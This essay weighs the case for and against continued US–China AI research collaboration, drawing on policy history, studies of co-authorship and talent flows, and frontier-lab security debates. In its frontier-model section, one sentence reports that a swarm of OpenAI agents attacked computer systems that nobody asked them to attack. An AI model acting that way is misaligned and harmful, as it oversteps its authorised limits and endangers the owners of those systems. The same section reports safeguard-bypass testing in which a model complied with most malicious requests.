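# Should open international AI research collaboration continue despite US–China rivalry?

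## The AAAI panel's question and how US and Chinese AI research became linked

AI research in the United States and China has developed through constant exchange. Scientists in the two countries write papers together, attend the same conferences and build on each other's published code, and many Chinese students train in American laboratories. Much of this research is open, meaning that anyone may use the results and often the code and data. The two governments also treat each other as military and technological rivals. Since about 2018, American officials and legislators have pressed for limits on the exchange, and many scientists have resisted them.

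The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is one of the field's main scientific societies. At its annual conference in March 2025, its outgoing president, Francesca Rossi of IBM Research, announced a long report on the state of the field (Smith, *Report on the future of AI research*, 2025). The last of the report's 17 chapters is on geopolitics (AAAI, 2025). In her introduction, Rossi writes that companies and countries are competing fiercely to lead in AI, and that this rivalry may affect access to research results and infrastructure, and efforts at global governance. She concludes that AI research needs international cooperation.

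Rossi states that conclusion in half a sentence, without naming any country. The step from premise to conclusion is also open to challenge, because someone who worries about China's military can agree that rivalry will restrict access to results and think that access should be restricted.

AAAI was more selective about partners when it addressed the US government that same month. Its *AI Action Plan RFI Response* (2025), a submission on federal AI policy, recommends joint work with allies such as the United Kingdom and with "like-minded nations", and does not mention China. But it also asks the government to encourage open-source releases of AI advances and data sets, which researchers in Shanghai can download as easily as researchers in London.

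The report's panel and survey may not represent the whole field. Rossi chose the panel's 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 through monthly calls and one full-day meeting. Of the 25 people listed, including Rossi, 16 have American affiliations (counting IBM) and the rest work in Europe, Canada, Japan or South Korea. None of them, and none of the 15 additional contributors, has an affiliation in mainland China. The panel also ran a survey, which drew 475 respondents; AAAI has more than 8,000 members. Academics made up 67% of respondents and corporate researchers 19%. North America accounted for 53%, Asia for 20% and Europe for 19%, and the introduction gives no separate figure for China. Respondents chose which topics to answer, so a single chapter can draw on far fewer people. Only 31% answered the questions on robots and embodied AI, for example, and AAAI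 warns of self-selection there.

So the report is decent evidence of what senior academics in North America and Europe think, but weak evidence of what researchers in China, the other half of the collaboration, think.

### The two positions

The simplest case for openness is that it speeds everyone up. A laboratory in Boston doesn't have to rediscover a result published in Beijing, and vice versa. Many American scientists hold this view strongly. When the main science agreement between the two governments came within a week of expiring in August 2023, the Stanford physicists Steve Kivelson and Peter Michelson wrote a letter of protest and gathered more than 1,000 endorsements by the deadline. The journalist KC Cole, who describes the letter in Scientific American's *Broken U.S.-China Science Cooperation Needs Repair, Not Persecution*, also argues that contact between scientists helps security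 because it lets enemies keep track of each other. She recalls Pief Panofsky, founder of the Stanford accelerator laboratory, saying during the Vietnam War that such contacts teach you "that your enemy isn't 10 feet tall—or 10 inches tall."

The opposing case is that openness also helps a military rival advance faster. In June 2023, members of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party recommended letting the same agreement expire. The Quincy Institute's *Bridging the Divide*, which favours a new agreement, reports that one of their concerns was that some joint research may have indirectly helped China modernise its armed forces.

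Both claims can be true of the same piece of work. People disagree partly about relative gains. If each country advances by a year, an economist sees two gains, while a defence planner asks whether the gap between the countries has narrowed. They also disagree about what a given restriction would withhold. Barring an American from writing a paper with a Chinese colleague stops them from learning from each other what people pick up by working side by side, such as which experiments failed and how to get a method running, but it does not keep the result out of China once the paper is public.

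### The 1979 agreement

US President Jimmy Carter and the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping signed the US–China science and technology agreement on 31 January 1979, weeks after their governments had established diplomatic relations. The US wanted closer ties with China partly to counter the Soviet Union. *U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement* (2024), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the nonpartisan staff who serve Congress, describes it as an umbrella agreement. It sets the terms on which government agencies may exchange scientists and students, share information, and run joint projects, courses and conferences, but it doesn't require them to do any research. Information from the projects is to be public unless the parties agree otherwise. About 30 protocols between agencies and 40 sub-agreements cover specific fields, such as agriculture, health, energy and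 nuclear safety.

AI is not among the fields the Service lists. The agreement probably mattered to AI mainly because it provided the framework for Chinese students and scholars to study in the United States. By 2023 the United States had an estimated 124,350 Chinese graduate students, a quarter of its international graduate students. A reported 469 Americans were studying in China.

Observers have long disputed which country gained more from the agreement. *The U.S.-China Science and Technology Cooperation Agreement Is Not Yet Obsolete*, an essay by Deborah Seligsohn and Scott Kennedy for the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a decades-long joint study that helped prevent millions of birth defects and shared influenza surveillance that improved the seasonal flu vaccine. On the other side, US patent officials in 2017 identified more than 400 Chinese patents from projects under the agreement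 that China had commercialised without commercial benefit to the United States. The Congressional Research Service gives no count of American patents from the same projects, so the figure shows that China profited but not how lopsided the exchange was. Critics also complain that China is an unreliable partner. It has reportedly withheld influenza strains that US vaccine makers needed, and in 2019 it cut off access to US-funded coronavirus work in Wuhan.

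China rose from seventh in research spending in 1991 to second in 2021 among countries reporting to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. Supporters of the agreement infer that Americans now have more to learn from China, while sceptics infer that China needs American help less and may shut the United States out of fields as it masters them.

The agreement has lapsed more than once. The State Department's *Scientific and Technological Cooperation* (2018) records that it terminated on 26 October 2017 and that the two governments revived it three months later with a backdated six-month extension. It ran out again on 27 August 2024, and on 13 December they signed a protocol extending it for five years from the August date, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. extend agreement on science, technology cooperation for further 5 years* (2024).

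McKenzie (2024), in *US and China Narrow Scope of S&T Cooperation Agreement*, reports that the renewed agreement covers only basic research and explicitly excludes work on developing critical and emerging technologies, which US government lists define to include AI. The earlier version also applied to universities and students, but Seligsohn and Kennedy note that the new one applies only between governments. It also commits both sides not to detain visiting scientists arbitrarily or bar them from leaving, and an annex calls for transparency and reciprocity in data. Representative John Moolenaar, the Republican who chaired the House Select Committee, condemned the renewal as an attempt to constrain the incoming administration.

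The practical loss for AI may be small. The US government had always held that the agreement governed only its own agencies' work, while the Chinese government read it as endorsing scientific cooperation in general. CSIS considers it unclear whether the narrower text will affect work with Chinese scientists at all, since researchers outside government do most of that work. The number of joint papers (those with at least one author at an institution in each country) had been falling since 2018, well before the text changed.

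### Fundamental research and the export rules

A second policy, from 1985, matters more to the ordinary AI researcher. President Ronald Reagan's administration was then trying to keep sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc, and universities feared that this would stifle normal science. The White House (1985) acknowledged that concern when it announced a new directive, NSDD-189. The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design and production. The products of fundamental research are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". Where national security requires control, the government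 should rely mainly on classification, which means declaring the work secret.

Whether research counts as fundamental depends mainly on whether its results are shared openly, and very little on its subject. A published method for recognising objects in aerial photographs can count, even if an air force might use it, while a minor software improvement that a company keeps to itself does not. Universities therefore guard the status carefully. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021), for example, separates research that staff can share freely from research whose results they can share only within limits.

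The directive never fully protected research from restrictions. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described academics' relief at the directive but warned of a loophole in its wording. Export law also continued to apply, even inside US laboratories. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explains in *What is a deemed export?* that releasing controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States counts as an export to that person's country. An employer or university may therefore need a licence before its staff discuss such technology with a foreign colleague, although permanent residents are exempt from the rule.

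The Code of Federal Regulations' *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) exempts technology or software from these export rules if it arises from fundamental research and the researchers intend to publish it. Under a note to the exception, controlled technology that someone releases *in order to conduct* the research remains subject to the rules.

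Suppose a Chinese doctoral student at an American university designs a new way to train neural networks. She can discuss it with her group, write it up and take the idea home without a licence, because the group intends to publish. But if a chip company lends the group confidential design files for a controlled processor, her adviser may need a licence before showing them to her, even though the group will publish its paper.

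Most academic AI research has easily qualified for the exception. A company's AI work qualifies only as long as the company intends to publish it. If the company decides to keep its methods secret, they no longer qualify, even though the law hasn't changed.

### The Wolf Amendment and the separate channels

Congress has also used its control of spending. In 2011 Representative Frank Wolf, a Virginia Republican who chaired the House subcommittee responsible for NASA's budget, added a clause that bars NASA from spending money on bilateral work with China unless Congress or a special certification allows it. Legislators have repeatedly renewed this Wolf Amendment, and some now want similar restrictions beyond NASA.

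The Wolf Amendment's history shows how easily a limit on one kind of contact can spread to another. In 2013, organisers of an astronomy conference at a NASA centre turned away Chinese scientists. Wolf himself objected that his amendment covered only bilateral dealings, and this was a multilateral meeting open to individuals. NASA reversed the decision.

AI knowledge has moved between the United States and China through at least five channels, and each was subject to different US rules before 2018.

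| Channel | What passes through it | Main US rules before 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Joint projects | Shared data, labour and sometimes money | The 1979 agreement for government agencies; the Wolf Amendment for NASA |
| Students and staff | Skills, habits of work, personal ties | Visas; the deemed-export rule where technology is controlled |
| Publication | Results, often code and data | Generally none, unless the work is classified |
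| Conferences | Early results and informal contact | Visas; open presentations treated much like publication |
| Company labs | Training, and methods that may never reach a journal | Export rules, with no exception for unpublished company technology |

A government could shut down everything in the first row without affecting the third. It could also deny a student a visa, but she could still download every paper her intended adviser writes.

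### Company laboratories in China

In 1998 Microsoft opened a research laboratory in Beijing, now called Microsoft Research Asia, which became the best-known Western AI laboratory in China. Its most influential work is probably a 2015 paper on residual networks by Kaiming He, Xiangyu Zhang, Shaoqing Ren and Jian Sun. Very deep neural networks were hard to train at the time, and adding layers could make the results worse. The researchers added shortcuts that carry the input *x* around a block of layers and add it back at the end, so the block outputs *F(x) + x* and its layers have to learn only the correction *F(x)*. With this change they trained a 152-layer network and won that year's main image-recognition contest. Large language models still use these shortcuts in every layer.

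The four researchers published the method openly, and American companies gained from it as much as Chinese ones did. Kaiming He moved to Facebook's research laboratory in the United States and later to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Jian Sun became chief scientist of Megvii, a Beijing face-recognition company that the US Commerce Department put on a trade blacklist in 2019 over the surveillance of Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Other alumni of the laboratory helped build Alibaba's cloud business and SenseTime, which was blacklisted the same day as Megvii. Supporters of open collaboration can therefore cite the laboratory for the paper it produced, while opponents can cite it for where its alumni went to work.

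Western companies have since pulled back. IBM closed its research and development operation in China in 2024, and Amazon's cloud division shut its AI laboratory in Shanghai in 2025. Microsoft kept its Beijing laboratory open through both closures, while adding branches in Vancouver, Tokyo and Singapore.

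## The China Initiative and the fall in joint work since 2018

Until 2018, American limits on work with China were mostly rules about money, visas and exports. On 1 November 2018, the Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme of investigations and prosecutions. Its aim was to counter threats from China to national security, according to the law firm Skadden's *DOJ Steps Back From China Initiative* (2022). The department mainly pursued people who stole trade secrets from American companies, but it also pursued researchers who hid Chinese posts or funding from the US agencies that paid for their work.

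The government could cite real thefts. Matthew Olsen, who later closed the programme, listed some in his speech *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022). Chinese agents had stolen advanced semiconductor technology, and seeds that had taken years of research and millions of dollars to develop. His department had also prosecuted four recent espionage cases involving China.

### How the academic cases ended

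Most cases against academics concerned undisclosed ties to China. Scientists who apply for federal research money have to list their other posts and funding. When an application left out a Chinese connection, prosecutors could treat the omission as a false statement or grant fraud, without alleging that the scientist had leaked anything. The joint research was usually legal, and much of it was fundamental research that the scientists meant to publish. A conviction could therefore depend on what the scientist intended when filling in the form and whether the omission mattered to the agency. *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin et al., 2022) reports that about 150 academics were under open investigation and two dozen faced criminal charges.

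The best-known conviction is that of Charles Lieber, a Harvard nanotechnology professor who isn't of Chinese descent. In December 2021 a jury found that he had lied to federal investigators about his part in the Thousand Talents Program, a Chinese state scheme for recruiting academics from abroad, and had failed to report income from a university in Wuhan. His work in Wuhan was not itself a crime. Defenders of the China Initiative cite his case. The Michigan Star's *DOJ Kills the China Initiative, Kowtowing to a Chinese-American Group*, which attacks the initiative's closure from the political right, adds that the Justice Department's website listed eight other successes from 2021.

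After Gang Chen, a former head of mechanical engineering at MIT, was arrested on 14 January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. MIT's president, Rafael Reif, publicly defended him, explaining that Chinese university funding prosecutors had cited was for MIT and not for Chen personally. A year later prosecutors dropped every charge. They admitted that they could no longer meet their burden of proof, as the law firm Dechert notes in *Department of Justice "China Initiative" Dead in Name, Alive in Substance*.

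By then the objections had spread beyond MIT. In September 2021, 177 Stanford faculty members asked Attorney General Merrick Garland to end the programme. They argued that it had strayed from its focus on espionage, was hurting American research, and encouraged racial profiling. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024) note in *Building a Wall Around Science* that faculty at Yale, Princeton and the University of Pennsylvania also sent protests.

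Olsen announced the end of the programme on 23 February 2022, after a review of about three months. He didn't concede that prosecutors had been biased, and said that genuine security concerns had driven their work. He argued that grouping cases under one country's name had made people think the department applied a lower standard to anyone with ties to China. That cost it the trust of Chinese-American communities, which the Chinese government also targets. He also accepted that grant prosecutions could chill research. Roll Call's *Justice Department expands effort to tackle tech-enabled threats* (2022) adds the less flattering background that the department had been losing high-profile cases against scientists.

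Investigations continued, but Olsen promised that his division would supervise academic cases more closely and would consider the evidence of intent, whether an omission was material, and any link to national or economic security. Scientists who voluntarily corrected their forms would be less likely to face charges. The collapsed cases suggest that prosecuting people over grant forms was a poor way to find out whether China had gained anything improperly from American laboratories, though they don't show that it hadn't.

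### What the studies found

Between December 2021 and March 2022, Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 researchers of Chinese origin at American universities. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, 65% worried about collaborating with China and 61% had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% now wanted to avoid applying for them, usually because they feared legal liability for a mistake on a form. Engineers and computer scientists, who include most academic AI researchers, were especially likely to want to avoid grants.

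These percentages are probably too high for the whole population. The researchers ran the survey on behalf of the Asian American Scholar Forum, an organisation that grew out of Chen's case, and they had no national list from which to draw a random sample. They warn that both of the main likely biases exaggerate the harm. Still, two similar surveys gave consistent results, and even a heavily discounted version would describe a lot of frightened scientists. (89% also said that they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.)

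Scientists who think about leaving may not go, but the same team also tracked actual departures. It used the affiliations on published papers to follow scientists with Chinese surnames who began their careers in the United States and later moved abroad. *Reverse Brain Drain?*, the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' summary of the final version of the work, reports 900 departures in 2010 and 2,621 in 2021, with a 75% rise after the programme began. Two-thirds of those who left in 2021 went to mainland China or Hong Kong, up from about half in 2010. One prominent returnee was Song-Chun Zhu, who had directed a computer vision centre at UCLA and became dean of Peking University's Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

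It is hard to know how many of these people left because of the China Initiative, since comparing departures before and after it began also captures the effects of other changes. Departures were already climbing steadily before 2018. China was spending heavily on science and offering returnees money and prestige, and by around 2020 it had become the world's largest producer of scientific articles, according to the Quincy Institute. The pandemic then closed borders.

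A better design compares a group singled out by US policy with one that faced the same general conditions but was not singled out. If the two groups followed similar trends before the policy and diverged afterwards, the policy is a more plausible cause. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) made this comparison in the life sciences. It studied a campaign by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, that ran alongside the China Initiative. By July 2021 the campaign had involved at least 214 scientists, nearly all because of links to China. The study compared 35,140 American scientists who had published with colleagues in China between 2010 and 2014 with 78,086 whose foreign co-authors all came from other countries.

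After 2018, the scientists with Chinese ties published only about 2% fewer life-science papers than expected from the comparison group, but citations to their papers fell by about 10%. The researchers can't tell whether the papers got worse or other scientists became reluctant to cite them. The decline began in 2019, before the pandemic, and leaving out papers about COVID made no difference. It was also larger in fields that relied more on NIH money. These findings are decent evidence that policy did some of the damage. But they don't fully separate its effects from the pandemic's, because the data run to 2021 and China's border controls may have hurt people with Chinese partners more than others.

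The team's interviews with 12 scientists help explain the numbers. Two lost their NIH funding for several years, and one of them almost completely closed the laboratory. Others never faced an investigation but stopped starting projects with China because a reporting mistake now seemed too dangerous. They lost access to Chinese equipment and a good source of graduate students.

Flynn and colleagues deal with the pandemic more simply, by ending their data in 2019. They examined the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering, and inferred from names which students were ethnically Chinese. From 2016 onwards, these students were 15% less likely to enrol in an American doctoral programme than a comparison with other students would predict (a drop of 3.5 percentage points from an average of 24%). The drop was larger among graduates of top universities. China's growing appeal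 doesn't explain this well, because the missing students mostly went to other English-speaking countries and were no more likely to stay in China.

The effects begin in 2016, two years before the China Initiative, so the study measures the whole deterioration in relations, including campaign rhetoric and public hostility, and can't isolate the programme's effect. The researchers think perceived hostility mattered more than formal rules, partly because the effects also reached ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries. The sample is also limited to people who chose to post a CV, who publish more than average.

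The same study found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 8–11% less productive, while researchers in China who had relied on American science saw little or no decline. That is an awkward result for anyone who supports restrictions as a way to slow China. Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2025) did find harm in China, however. They compared Chinese researchers who had collaborated with Americans to those who had collaborated with Europeans, and estimated that the China Initiative cut the first group's yearly citations by 6%. Both groups lived through China's boom and the pandemic there, so this design is probably the best of these at separating the Initiative's impact from the effects of both.

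These results are compatible. A chemist in Nanjing who had worked with an American group lost a partner after 2018, but one who had only read American papers could keep reading them. Restrictions on people do seem to hurt China somewhat, but they also hurt American science, and the studies differ too much in field and method to compare the size of the two losses. None of the studies isolates AI. AI researchers depend less on NIH grants than biologists do and have more companies competing to hire them, so the life-science figures may overstate the harm in AI.

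Reluctance to collaborate with scientists in China has outlasted the China Initiative. Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, asked 7,154 scientists based in the United States to judge a hypothetical grant proposal that had passed peer review and was neither classified nor subject to export controls. They randomly varied whether the foreign partner worked in Germany or China. When the partner worked in Germany, 47.5% of the scientists would fund the project unconditionally, compared with 29.7% when the partner worked in China. Among 1,249 members of the US policy community, the shares were 68.2% and 27.6%. Asian scientists showed the same gap as others.

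Only the country changed, so neither the pandemic nor the quality of the proposal can explain the difference. But the experiment doesn't show how much of the wariness dates from the China Initiative, and real grant panels deliberate before they decide. Most of the scientists who withheld full support from the Chinese project wanted safeguards, such as screening for military links, and only 4.5% would have rejected it.

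### Joint AI papers

The number of joint US–China AI papers grew rapidly, then levelled off. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 counted about four times as many in 2021 as in 2010, but an increase of only 2.1% between 2020 and 2021. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, puts the peak for AI in 2019. The two counts differ slightly, probably because databases classify AI differently, but in both, rapid growth ended at about the same time. Even so, the two countries produced more than 46,000 joint AI papers over a decade, more than any other pair of countries, according to The National's *Chart of the week* (2025), which uses Georgetown University data.

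The slowdown in US–China joint work since 2018 follows a much longer relative decline. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, analysed almost two million AI papers published between 1990 and 2021. For each year, they built random versions of the global collaboration network that preserved, on average, each country's number of partners and total number of joint papers. The actual number of US–China papers kept growing, but since the 2000s it has fallen further and further below the number in the random networks.

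Politics may explain only part of that gap. Gallo and colleagues found that the largest producers of AI research were mostly drifting apart. The same was true of the most productive countries within Europe, where France and Germany are hardly rivals in the way the United States and China are. Large research systems may rely less on each other as they grow.

WIRED's *The US and China Are Collaborating More Closely on AI* found 134 joint US–China papers among the 4,497 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2024, and 141 among 5,290 in 2025. The number rose slightly, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%.

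A shortfall of 17 papers is small enough to be chance, and the method adds some error. The journalist Will Knight had an AI coding model search the author lists for American and Chinese institutions, and he checked as many results by hand as he could. His total for 2025 is also about 500 papers below the number NeurIPS accepted. The count suggests that collaboration at the top of the field is rare and roughly stable. It gives little support to the article's headline if "more closely" means that the two countries are growing closer.

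Knight also counted how often each side builds on the other's work. The transformer, the Google design behind today's language models, featured in 292 papers with authors at Chinese institutions, and Meta's Llama models were a key element in 106. Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, appeared in 63 papers with American authors. The transformer figure looks low, since nearly every language model uses that design. The search probably found only papers that discuss it explicitly. Even so, the figure is about twice the number of joint papers. Most of the exchange between the two countries at NeurIPS seems to happen through published methods and downloadable models.

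AI research has more impact when China and the US collaborate, according to a study of more than 350,000 AI scientists and five million papers (AlShebli, Memon and colleagues, 2024, *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together*). Some of the advantage may be an artefact, because strong researchers find foreign partners more easily and a paper with authors in both countries has two home audiences to cite it. The finding is still hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans contribute to these partnerships without benefiting.

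### Where Chinese-born AI researchers work

Several studies have tracked researchers through NeurIPS author lists, using the country of a person's first degree as a rough stand-in for origin. The 2019 figures below come from *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), and the later ones from the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026).

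| Share of NeurIPS authors sampled | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took their first degree in China | 29% | 46% | 57% |
| Work in the United States | 59% | 46% | 34% |
| Work in China | 11% | 27% | 41% |
| Of those with a first degree from China, work in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |

The direction is clear, but the exact figures are less certain. The 2019 sample had 675 authors and the 2025 sample more than 10,000. Sheehan and Zhuang give slightly different shares for 2022, with 42% working in the United States and 28% in China. Stan (2026) explains in *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* that the career data come from histories researchers enter themselves on the conference's submission site. NeurIPS authorship probably undercounts Americans at the companies building the most capable models, because these companies now publish much less of their best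 work.

The United States still depends on Chinese talent. In 2022, 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities, according to Paulson Institute figures in KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*. The Carnegie Endowment reports that this share had risen by another four percentage points by 2025. The share can rise even as a larger proportion of Chinese graduates stay in China, because the total number of Chinese graduates in the field has grown so quickly. In the 2025 sample, the United States still had a net gain of 2,145 researchers from abroad, while China had a net loss of 1,729.

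The falling American share doesn't seem to come mainly from researchers leaving the country. Sheehan and Zhuang looked up where the 100 researchers in the 2019 sample who had studied in China and then worked at American institutions were in 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and three were elsewhere. Of those who stayed, 41 worked for companies, 40 were professors and six were doctoral students or postdoctoral researchers. That is more than might be expected from a survey in which 61% had thought about leaving, though these 100 were unusually successful and had some of the best job offers in the world.

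So the change is happening mostly earlier in careers, when good Chinese students decide whether to go abroad at all. Chinese enrolment in American higher education peaked at 372,000 in 2019, according to *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* (Simon, 2026). The Carnegie Endowment gives two likely reasons why more AI researchers stay in China: the country's AI industry now has plenty of jobs, and tighter visa rules make it harder to get into the United States. Carnegie's data can't show how much each contributes.

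The few who do return can matter a great deal. Five of the 10 returnees became professors at leading Chinese universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One of the founders, Yang Zhilin, earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot AI, which has raised more than a billion dollars. Although a security official could reasonably count him as a loss to the United States, Moonshot releases its Kimi models for anyone to download, and many American start-ups now build products on Kimi and other Chinese open models.

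## Security fears and shared safety research in the age of frontier models, from 2023

The argument about working with China changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Until then, most AI research had produced methods for one kind of task. A better way to recognise images was useful to an army only after its engineers had collected pictures, trained a network and built it into a weapon. A single language model of the kind behind ChatGPT can write software, translate intercepted messages and look for flaws in a computer network. Training one can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but a thief can copy its weights, the file of numbers that training produces, for almost nothing.

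Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable models, also stopped publishing their methods. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Because such methods are secret, they don't count as fundamental research.

But powerful models also create dangers that both countries share. In 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the frontier lab Anthropic, cites the incident as a reason to slow the whole industry (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026).

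Security advocates worry that China could benefit from joint research with institutions tied to its military, theft from frontier labs, and models that anyone can download.

### Joint work with military-linked institutions

The main recent evidence on joint research is *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. Investigators found about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon support and involved Chinese partners. Roughly 800 of these involved Chinese defence entities. One project studied high-stakes decisions under uncertainty, and its Chinese partners included Beihang University, which has close ties to the People's Liberation Army. The committee thought the work could be used in electronic warfare.

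The committee announced the study under the title *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025). The claim about billions is much weaker than the count of papers. The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military* explains that the $2.5 billion in question is the full value of some 700 grants. That is about $3.6 million and two joint papers per grant, and a grant of that size normally pays for a lot of other work. A shared byline also doesn't show that any of the money went to China.

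Critics object to counting papers at all. Co-authorship reveals little about how closely people worked together, or whether they did. Papers also appear long after the research, so an author's listed institution may not be where they did the work. The count covers all of science, so it doesn't show how much of the joint work was in AI.

Even if the total is heavily discounted, several hundred papers is a lot, and it's hard to see why the Pentagon should pay for research with laboratories that serve China's armed forces. But the remedy could be fairly narrow, since a rule against defence-linked partners would leave about 600 of the 1,400 papers unaffected. The committee has since applied a similar method to the Energy Department in *Containment Breach*, and has used its findings to press for new funding rules.

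### Theft from frontier labs

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it, and someone who steals the methods behind it can train their own. The best documented theft involved other trade secrets. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and the software that links them into supercomputers, while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. A jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

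Amodei thinks methods are at risk too. In a March 2025 talk at the Council on Foreign Relations (*CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*), he said that some secrets worth $100 million are only a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding, though he cited no specific case. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the labs' security was so poor that they were in effect handing their secrets to the Chinese Communist Party.

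The most detailed plan for better security is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024). It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to breaking into the building. It also defines five levels of security, ranging from one that should stop amateurs to one that should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought labs would probably need government help to reach the highest level. More immediate steps include keeping fewer copies of the weights, limiting who can access them and hiring outsiders to attempt a break-in.

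Anthropic adopted one such measure in May 2025, limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its model weights. The files are so large that copying them under the limit should take long enough for staff to notice. Anthropic did not expect its new protections to stop the most sophisticated state attackers.

The usual objection to tighter security is that suspicion will drive away Chinese-born researchers, on whom American labs depend heavily. One such researcher, the physicist Yao Shunyu, moved from Anthropic to Google DeepMind in 2025 and wrote that about 40% of his reason for leaving was disagreement with Anthropic's statements about China. But Google DeepMind is also American-owned, and most of the leading Chinese-born researchers whom Sheehan and Zhuang traced were still at American institutions in 2025.

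The strength of the objection depends on what a lab wants to protect. Measures that protect weights, such as the limit on outgoing data, apply to every employee and needn't offend anyone. Methods are harder to protect, because an employee can memorise a few lines of code and take them to the next job. A lab that worries about methods will be tempted to judge people by where they come from, but it would lose talent that way and still not stop an American who steals for money.

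### Open-weight models

Users of a closed model send their requests to a company, which can refuse them, keep records and cut off accounts. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, retrain it for a new purpose and remove its safeguards against dangerous requests, and the developer can't take the model back. But the downloader usually doesn't get the training data, the full training code or the record of failed experiments, and still needs costly chips to run a large model for many users.

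A real example supports the security worry. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had adapted Meta's Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for military intelligence. Meta replied that it hadn't authorised the use, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own. Both points seem fair. Meta's licence banned military use, although the ban didn't prevent it, and ChatBIT used a small, old model, with no sign that it gave China an ability it otherwise lacked.

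American export policy has treated open weights much like published papers. A Biden administration rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted open ones. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May.

Chinese developers had done most of the borrowing, building on Llama and on American research papers. On 20 January 2025 the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason step by step before it answers. OpenAI had introduced a model of this kind four months earlier but kept its training method secret. DeepSeek gave away R1's weights and published a paper that explained the main idea.

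For each mathematics or programming problem, the model writes a group of answers and an automatic check gives each one a reward, *r*. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to this score:

(*r* − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The method makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. It doesn't need a person to write out the correct reasoning or a second large model to estimate how good each answer is. Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, an American company that hosts open models, began a public attempt to reproduce it. American academics thus learned from a Chinese company how to train a kind of model that an American company had introduced but kept proprietary.

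DeepSeek had also built some of the smaller models it released with R1 on Llama, and OpenAI accused it of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar accusation against three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. If that is right, keeping a model's weights secret slows imitation but doesn't prevent it.

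By late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, and American officials worry more about everyone else downloading Chinese models than about what China might download. Beijing is courting other countries with open models, as Roytburg (2026) describes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American companies to release open models too. In September 2025, US government testers found that when they used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

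In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defence was for American labs to stay ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But Washington can't recall weights that DeepSeek has already published. If it stopped American companies from releasing open models, it would withhold little from China and leave American start-ups and universities more dependent on Chinese models.

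### Two lab leaders on China

Lab leaders disagree about whether the United States can stay ahead through secrecy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. He opposes a general pause partly for this reason, but he wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips.

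Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee in December 2025 that access to advanced chips, and to the tools that make them, was the most important controllable factor in whether China could catch up (Chhabra, 2025). He also pointed out that Anthropic had cut off companies anywhere in the world whose majority owners are based in China. If Chhabra is right about chips, limits on joint papers and conferences are at best a secondary way to preserve an American lead.

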